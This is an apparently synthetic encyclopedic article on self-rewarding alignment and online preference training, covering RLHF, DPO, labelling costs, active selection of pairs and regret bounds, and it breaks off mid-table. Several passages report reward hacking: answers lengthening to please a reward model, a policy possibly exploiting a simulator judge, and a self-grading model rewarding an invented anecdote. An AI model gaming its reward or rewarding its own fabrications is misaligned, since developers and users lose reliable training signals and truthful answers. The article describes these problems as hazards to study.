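# Self-rewarding alignment: replacing fresh human feedback in online preference training

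## Preference training and the need for fresh comparisons

Self-rewarding alignment is a family of methods for training a language model partly or wholly on its own judgements. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text-predicting models into assistants. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the model is trained to produce answers like the ones they chose. This works best when people keep comparing the newest model's answers, because older comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Collecting fresh comparisons is slow and expensive, so self-rewarding methods are designed to work without most of them.

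People compare answers because recognising a good one is often much easier than specifying what makes it good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy for a reward that no one can state precisely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an ancestor of today's language-model methods, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair.

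### One prompt, two answers

RLHF for language models usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on good example answers. This produces the starting policy. A policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting policy becomes the reference model.

Suppose the prompt is "Why are there leap years?" and the policy produces two answers. Answer A explains that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to orbit the Sun, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. Answer B says that leap years exist because February is short. A labeller picks Answer A. The two answers and the labeller's choice make up one preference pair.

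No one can label every answer the policy will ever give, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It gives each response a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

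Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of the choices that labellers actually made.

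The last phase trains the policy to give high-scoring answers without wandering too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score, over the training prompts, of responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's responses, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy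 makes answer A four times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty for A is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.14, compared with A's score of 1.5.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, and it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those people compared.

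The same paper's own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

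where $y_w$ is the winning response of a pair, $y_l$ is the losing one, and the average runs over all pairs in the dataset. The other symbols mean what they did before. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's score, a substitution that follows from the objective above. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss on the leap-year pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If an update doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.63 (again with $\beta = 0.1$). Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get more weight in the update.

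### Offline, periodic and online training

The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the two answers or when, so developers can train on a downloaded dataset of old comparisons between other models' answers, and many do. Testing whether this works as well as comparing the policy's own current answers means comparing schedules, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) defines three in one common setting.

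In offline training, the starting policy generates all the responses and the labeller compares them before training begins. Periodic training repeats a cycle of generating responses, labelling them and updating the policy, so each new batch of comparisons covers the latest policy's responses. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a period lasted 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 choices, after which the team retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data gathered so far. Fully online training updates both models slightly after every batch of 64 prompts. The term "online RLHF" often covers periodic and fully online training, since both collect labels on new responses during training.

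Large developers have mostly collected new comparisons periodically. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023), and sampled the responses from newer models as they became available. The share of near-ties rose steeply over the batches, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human annotations. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected to date but used only the latest batches for DPO.

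### Distribution shift

The case for this extra work rests on distribution shift, the mismatch between the labeled answers and the answers the policy now gives. After some training, the leap-year policy no longer cites February as the cause. It gives two accurate explanations, but one adds that 1900 was not a leap year and the other adds an invented anecdote about Julius Caesar. The old label, A over B, gives almost no information about which of these is better, so a reward model trained on a thousand such labels has to extrapolate.

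Preference models vary in how badly they extrapolate. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes one trained on data from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Llama and other models. On pairs written by the model its developers wanted to train, it agreed with human raters 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons only at the start led to bizarre play in the video game Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

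A reward can, however, stay fairly accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward while a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on questions with an answer key that the reward never saw. Across 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the reward's probabilities stayed within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy on average, compared with 14 for an ordinary judge built on the same network. The reward's average probability never exceeded the true accuracy. This is encouraging, but correctness against a key is a narrower target than what people like. For open-ended preferences, the common remedy is still to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026).

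### What online training gains

Theory suggests that fresh comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies coverage, roughly how well the responses sampled from one policy represent those of the ideal policy. Each online round moves the policy closer to the ideal, so its next responses cover the ideal better and the next labels carry more information. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while any method limited to the starting policy's responses needs, in the worst case, a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula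 applied to the true reward, which cannot be taken for granted when a model labels its own responses.

Measured gains are smaller but mostly in the same direction. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model on each schedule. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a fixed dataset with the policy's own answers on three different models and found mixed results. Most of the figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against a reference model's answers, with a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. The rows aren't directly comparable because the judges and set-ups differ.

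| Study | Policy | Test | Before | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500, % correct | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, % wins | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, three rounds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, % wins | 32.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, one round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, % wins | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
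| Sun and colleagues, one round | Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval, % wins | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, one round | Phi-2 | AlpacaEval, % wins | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The last two rows don't follow the pattern as neatly. Zephyr and Phi-2 started out much weaker than Llama, and a weak policy often produces two poor answers for the labeller to choose between. Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has an early stage, in which a model needs diverse examples from elsewhere, and a later one, in which it learns more from its own answers, which have improved by then. Zephyr's results fit this account well. After one round on the fixed dataset, a second round on that dataset added 3.0 points, while a round on Zephyr's own answers added 12.5. Online training therefore beats offline training for models that can already answer decently, which today includes most models that anyone would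 put through preference training.

For such models, the source of the answers seems to matter more than their quality. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B, and found gains of at most 1.7 points, and often none. Training on EuroLLM-9B's own answers had helped in 10 of 14 settings.

Fresh comparisons can also come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues scored 58.9% when they synced the answer-generating copy with the trained model only every hundred updates, which is no worse than the 58.7% from fully online training. For chat, they found a hundred updates too unstable, so they synced every five or ten and again came close to the fully online result. If labels can arrive in batches, human labellers could conceivably supply them during training.

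The largest claimed reduction in comparisons comes from Asghari and colleagues, whose best algorithm used fewer than 20,000 to match offline training on 200,000. That algorithm also selected informative pairs to compare, so online updating explains only part of the reduction. They also report that earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches, which theirs avoided by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

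People did not label answers during training in any of these comparisons. The labels came from reward models, a program that checks mathematical answers, or a simulator of human choices built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiments therefore isolate the value of labelling current answers when labels are instant and consistent. There is evidence from live human feedback, but it lacks an offline arm for comparison. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta put 15 successive versions of its social chat model through a cycle of deployment, annotation and retraining. Of the eight versions Meta tested publicly, seven raised user engagement in week-long controlled trials.

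### Where the labels come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and an environment responds, often with a reward. A robot's environment is the physical world or a simulation of it. A language model's environment is whatever reacts to its text, such as a paid annotator who prefers one answer, a user who taps a thumbs-up or keeps chatting, or a program that runs the code and reports whether the tests passed. Each reaction is a label, and somebody has to obtain it by hiring the annotator, waiting for the user or writing the tests. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) splits online RLHF into two questions: how to get new responses and how to get new preferences between them. Sampling from the current policy answers the first and takes some computing. Methods usually handle the second by assuming that an oracle, a source whose preferences count as correct, is available to rank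 every pair.

Preference judgments originally came from people. User reactions cost less than paid annotation but are noisier, so Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as their main training signal. Of the user signals they tried, they used only two, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, and only to help select training examples.

A fixed reward model is the usual replacement for fresh human feedback. It learns from a batch of answers that people label once, and can then score any number of new answers without further human work, though it is still subject to the distribution shift already described. Answer-checking programs work better when a question has a definite answer, but most of what people ask an assistant doesn't have one.

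Developers can also ask a different AI model to compare the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the idea to the 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where a language model produced preference labels from written principles, and cites a 2023 comparison that found AI labels gave results about as good as human labels. Ding and colleagues object that the approach assumes the feedback model's preferences already match the intended ones.

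Finally, the policy can label its own answers by judging them in words, scoring them with its own probabilities or checking whether several samples agree. Only this is self-rewarding in the strict sense. Training then has no outside source of labels, so nothing outside the model checks its errors. A model that states the Caesar anecdote as fact may well accept it as correct when grading.

Published systems often mix the sources, and the word "self-improving" in a paper's title does not show which ones it used. The method of Ding and colleagues starts from a fixed set of preference pairs, then has the policy label new ones. *AERO* (2026) sends some pairs to an oracle and has an ensemble of reward models label those on which its members agree. Both kinds of pair train the policy, but only the oracle's train the reward models, because training the ensemble on its own labels would gradually corrupt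 it. AERO is not self-rewarding by the strict definition, though it faces the same danger as methods that are.

Training can exploit the mistakes of any source of labels. Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that under hard enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while people's preference for the answers levels off or falls. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, the reward model favoured long answers, and the answers grew longer during online training.

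## What human feedback costs and how choosing questions well reduces it

The price of a human comparison depends mostly on how much the annotator has to read and know. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) estimates that paying a person to choose between two short summaries of a Reddit post costs $0.67. The estimate is based on Google Cloud's price for classification at the time, about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average of 304 words for the post and its two summaries. GPT-4 could make the same choice for about $0.06, including a second call with the summaries in reverse order to offset any position bias. These 2023 list prices exclude annotator training, higher pay for experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

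More recent prices for human labels range from about 8 cents to more than $10. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 5,000 human labels on TikTok comments for a hate-speech classifier cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Comparing two long answers takes much longer than reading one comment. For human preferences between chatbot answers, Lambert puts the price at $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for AI feedback.

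The 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected for *Llama 2* would have cost about $1.4 million at $1 each. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts, chose the better answer, and graded how much better it was on a four-point scale. The average example was about 800 tokens (word fragments) long over roughly four turns of conversation, three times the length of those in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset.

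### Costs beyond the annotator's pay

Expert annotators are scarce as well as expensive. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team that decides mid-project that it would rather label outputs from next month's model often can't postpone the work. Daniel Kang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data of all kinds now probably costs more than computing, though much of the growth in his estimate comes from one supplier, Mercor.

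Annotators also disagree. Lee and colleagues had three people rate each set of outputs, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7. The usual remedy is to pay several people to label each pair. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators labelled each pair, at a cost of ¥6.3 per pair. If every annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, so tripling the labelling cost removes a bit more than a third of the errors.

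Extra opinions help less when the two answers are about equally good. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators on 81% of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they had graded "negligibly better" or unsure. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its 2022 dataset, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), so it paid for some labels it didn't use. Near-ties become more common as a model improves, so the price of a useful label probably rises over successive rounds even if the price per label stays the same.

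Fresh labels also take time to arrive. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are partly spent on calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. The developer has to keep a suitable version of the model running for the annotators, write instructions that cover corner cases, and have the training code ready, because data that doesn't fit the pipeline becomes outdated. Some buyers have had to threaten legal action to get the data they ordered. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model, and treats this as a normal business cost.

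Annotator pay and the work of collecting repeated opinions on the same question grow with the number of labels, while delays and management work grow with the number of rounds. Self-labelling reduces all of these.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants three rounds of 10,000 comparisons. In a self-rewarding run, the policy might write four answers to each prompt and score each answer three times. That takes 12 judge calls per prompt, or 360,000 calls for 30,000 preference pairs. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates computing costs at $0.000134 per example, based on Amazon's rental price for A100 chips and a speed of 1,530 examples per chip every three minutes.

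| Labeller | Price per unit | Units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 list price for short summaries | $0.67 | 30,000 comparisons | $20,100 |
| People, Lambert's lower price | $1 | 30,000 comparisons | $30,000 |
| People, Lambert's higher price | $10 | 30,000 comparisons | $300,000 |
| Judge on rented chips | $0.000134 | 360,000 calls | $48 |
| Judge at one cent per call | $0.01 | 360,000 calls | $3,600 |
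| Judge at GPT-4's 2023 price | $0.0286 | 360,000 calls | $10,300 |

The $48 run would keep one chip busy for about 12 hours. To process more than eight examples a second, that chip must be running a fairly small model that writes very little. A large judge that reasons at length before giving a score could easily cost a hundred times as much. At GPT-4's 2023 price, the 12-call scheme would have cost half as much as human labelling, whereas Lee and colleagues' two-call scheme cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Self-labelling moves the cost to computation, where it grows with the model's size, the number of answers and the number of times the judge scores each answer.

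Training the policy costs little compared with human labels. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples with a lightweight method took about an hour on chips that rent for about $1.75 an hour. Self-rewarding training still has human costs, because a run often starts from seed data that people wrote or labeled, and someone has to check the final model.

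The table also doesn't account for differences in label quality. For helpful dialogue, the reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels agreed with new human preferences 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. For summaries, the figures were 79.3% and 74.2%. The cheaper AI labels may still be better value, but the price per label isn't enough to tell.

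### Asking fewer and better questions

The main alternative to self-labelling is to keep collecting labels from people, but fewer of them. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label, usually by estimating what is still uncertain given the labels collected so far. The most ambitious application of this idea to RLHF is the method of Asghari and colleagues, which used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of offline training on 200,000.

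The policy is a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. It trains on up to 200,000 varied prompts, including requests for writing, code, summaries and mathematics. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, and the algorithm may get feedback on only one pair.

To choose the pair, the algorithm needs an estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Google DeepMind's version adds 100 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of the same language model. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same choices. Where past labels settle a question, the heads mostly agree, and where they don't, the predictions scatter. All this adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. The algorithm asks about the pair on which the heads differ most:

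$$(y_*,\, y_*') = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two of the 16 answers, $z$ is the number of the head (1 to 100), and $p$ is that head's predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$.

Of the two later answers about leap years, one has the fact about 1900 and the other has the invented Caesar anecdote. If half the heads predict a 90% chance that the first answer wins and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label is strong evidence about which half is right. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, and one more label would give them very little information because they all predict that labellers would split evenly. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the average can waste questions on ties.

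The pairs the method picks look sensible. One prompt asked whether the sentiment of a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Training is fully online, so the reward model and then the policy get a small update after every 64 choices. When the policy compares answer $y$ with $y'$, the training signal for $y$ is

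$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ comes from the reward model's main head and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the team calls the affirmative nudge. Suppose $p$ is 0.73. Without the nudge, the better answer gets a signal of +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a value chosen here for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.21. The nudge prevents the collapse that earlier online algorithms suffered. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and stopping early avoided it, but both left the policy worse than the nudge did. One plausible reason for the nudge's success is that pushing down a bad answer frees probability for text that no one has examined, whereas pushing up a sampled answer puts the probability somewhere known.

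The policy also learns from pairs that no one labelled. After each update, the reward model scores the 16 answers, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest, as well as on the pair shown to the labeller. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods without a reward model, and none performed nearly as well.

These results have large caveats. All the "human" choices came from the Gemini 1.5 Pro simulator, a reward model trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random according to its predicted probability, which made the labels noisy but did not reproduce human fatigue or changing standards. The team also used the simulator to score the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would have scored well. The paper's headline 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to the win rates and extended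 it until a million labels with their method matched a billion offline labels, 5,000 times more than the 200,000 training prompts could supply.

Using human annotators would also make scheduling harder. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make 313 batches, and the algorithm needs each batch back before it can choose the next questions. With weekly deliveries, that would take six years. A team of annotators that returned a batch every hour would finish in about eight working weeks, which is feasible but requires a very different arrangement from the contract Lambert describes.

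Asghari and colleagues put the savings from earlier active methods at two to five times, which at $1 per comparison would cut the $30,000 human bill above to between $6,000 and $15,000. The tenfold saving from their own method would bring it to $3,000, slightly less than the $3,600 for 360,000 judge calls at a cent each. But that tenfold figure is relative to offline training, and three rounds of fresh labels would already capture some of the gain.

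### Which pairs are worth asking about

Other experiments with adaptive sampling gave conflicting results, partly because a pair can be informative in different ways. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had a pool of 30 open models answer each prompt. For most of the selection rules it tested, an AI judge labeled one pair per prompt. It then used each dataset to train both an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

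| Selection rule | Pair it tends to choose | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may both be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A likely best and a likely worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
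| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer over a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Ordinary Thompson sampling found good answers, as intended, but the judge then had to compare two good answers, and DPO learned little from the result.

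DeltaQwen produced the best policy without collecting any feedback, by assuming that the larger model's answer is always better. For DPO, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a wide gap in quality between the two answers, and the label may add little. However, DeltaQwen's data produced a poor reward model, and the policy gain shrank sharply when the team replaced DPO with two other training algorithms. Training a reward model to judge unfamiliar answers still requires varied comparisons.

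This helps explain why Asghari and colleagues gained from asking about uncertain pairs, while InfoMax did worse than random for DPO. Their uncertain pairs improve the reward model, which then supplies pairs with wide gaps for the policy. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since InfoMax beat random pairs by 1.9 points when training a reward model, and Melikidze and colleagues treat any difference below 2 as noise.

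*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from active selection in online DPO. Its method first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the answer pairs with the widest gap between the policy's own implied scores. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, this rarely beat random selection on win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did sometimes prevent severe drops in general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless with a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered its general benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average, with huge variation between runs, while active selection did not lower them. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger models.

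Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern model's random answers are already informative enough. That may be right for small models with cheap AI judges, but they tested only one selection method, which had no separate estimate of uncertainty like the 100 heads. Another possible explanation is that a policy's own scores are a poor guide to what it needs to learn.

The gains look much more dependable when the task is to rank a fixed list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and paired them as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players with similar records meet. Their best rule chooses pairs with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that one item wins. This value is highest when both items are equally likely to win. The rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons,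 while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, a reduction of about 86%. However, the simulation used the same 100 items in every round. A language model writes new answers each time, so it has to learn something from the labels that carries over to text no one has ranked.

### What regret bounds promise

Theorists usually measure the efficiency of online learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best possible policy over all rounds:

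$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, typically with one comparison in each, $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, but with the true reward in place of a learned one. A regret bound is a function of $T$ that $R(T)$ is guaranteed not to exceed. If the bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is at most a constant times 0.01. If it grows like $\ln T$, the limit is a different constant times about 0.0009. These constants can be enormous, so a bound that grows more slowly doesn't guarantee that fewer comparisons are needed.

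Many algorithms with such guarantees rely on optimism, which means giving extra credit to answers whose quality is uncertain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the credit from past comparisons:

$$b_t = \gamma_t \sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

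The vector $\psi$ describes the difference between two answers, using the language model's internal representations. The matrix $V_t$ records which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma_t$ and $\lambda$ are positive scaling numbers. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma_t$ held fixed, 99 comparisons along one direction of unit length cut that direction's bonus to a tenth of its starting value, while a direction with no comparisons keeps its full bonus. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier exploration methods, and their bound tightens when the comparisons cover the space well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

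Optimism can also fail badly. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An earlier optimistic algorithm measures its uncertainty mainly against the good answer, so the bad answers look worth exploring. It then draws both answers from the current policy and keeps comparing the two bad ones, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays far from ideal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

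Li and Yan address this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. They prove a bound that grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The proof covers a setting with no prompts and a fixed list of possible answers. The bound also contains the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for free-form text.

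A bonus may not be necessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that regret grows only logarithmically when the algorithm acts only on its current estimates. This works because the KL penalty keeps the ideal policy close enough to the reference model that every answer still has some chance of appearing. But the bound for general preferences contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is uninformative for a run of 10,000 comparisons, even if greedy sampling works well in practice.

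Low regret is also a slightly odd goal for someone buying labels. Regret counts every mediocre answer during training as a loss, but the buyer cares about the final model and may be willing to show annotators a bad answer if the comparison is useful. The results of Melikidze and colleagues illustrate this mismatch, since selection rules designed for low regret produced worse policies than choosing pairs at random. Most of these proofs also assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with one fixed reward, which idealizes annotators, who often disagree.

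Some theoretical work addresses the delay in waiting for annotators' answers. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove a bound that grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for a method that explores at random. A second version of their method gathers a batch of candidate comparisons, picks the most informative ones and updates the reward estimate only occasionally. Annotators can then work through the batch in parallel, which suits weekly deliveries much better than a method that needs answers after every 64 questions.

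## The model as judge of its own answers

Choosing questions well reduces the number of human comparisons, but people still have to make the ones that remain. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model make them instead. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades each against a written rubric, and trains on a preference pair made of its highest- and lowest-graded answers. The researchers argued that a reward model that stays fixed after learning from human labels limits how good the policy can become. If the policy judges its own answers, its judging might improve along with them.

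### One round, step by step

The experiment started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model not yet trained to follow instructions. The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations in which people had ranked the answers. It consisted of 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The judging examples took more work to build because Open Assistant has rankings but no written evaluations. The team fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 answers, had it grade human-written answers and explain each grade, and kept the evaluations that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The team also discarded some evaluations with a grade of 4, which the model gave too often.

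Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both parts produced the first model, M1. Training M1 on its own judgements produced M2, and repeating the process with M2 produced M3. Of the paper's three iterations, only the last two involve self-rewarding.

Each self-rewarding round began with new prompts, which Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's finished chat model, wrote after seeing eight examples. The model in training then sampled four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times, because its grades varied between attempts. The average grade became the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal, and DPO trained the model on the pairs.

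The judge prompt asks for a justification of up to 100 words and then a grade out of five, which the judge builds up one point at a time:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is comprehensive, well organised and clearly from an AI assistant.
5. It shows expert knowledge, fits the question closely and contains nothing extraneous.

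No point in this rubric depends explicitly on whether the answer is true. The prompt's wording also greatly affects how often the model agrees with human rankings. The model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described the grades as levels of quality to choose from. Guessing would give 50%, so the second prompt probably produced many ties, which would count as misses.

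Here is how a round might treat the leap-year question, with invented grades:

| Answer to "Why are there leap years?" | Grades | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct explanation | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| B: blames the shortness of February | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |
| C: correct, and adds that 1900 was not a leap year | 5, 3, 5 | 4.33 |
| D: correct, and adds an invented anecdote about Julius Caesar | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |

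The judge treats the anecdote as expert detail, so the pair ranks D over B. Most of the difference between these two answers is correct astronomy, so the pair is still useful. But it also rewards the anecdote, and the two honest answers, A and C, are not used in training.

The first self-rewarding round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The losing answers in these pairs were necessary. The model did not improve when Yuan and colleagues added only high-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data.

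### Results for Llama 2

GPT-4 compared successive models on 256 test prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. A split decision counted as a tie. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, and M3 won 47.7% of its comparisons with M2 and lost 12.5%. Other measures moved less uniformly:

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
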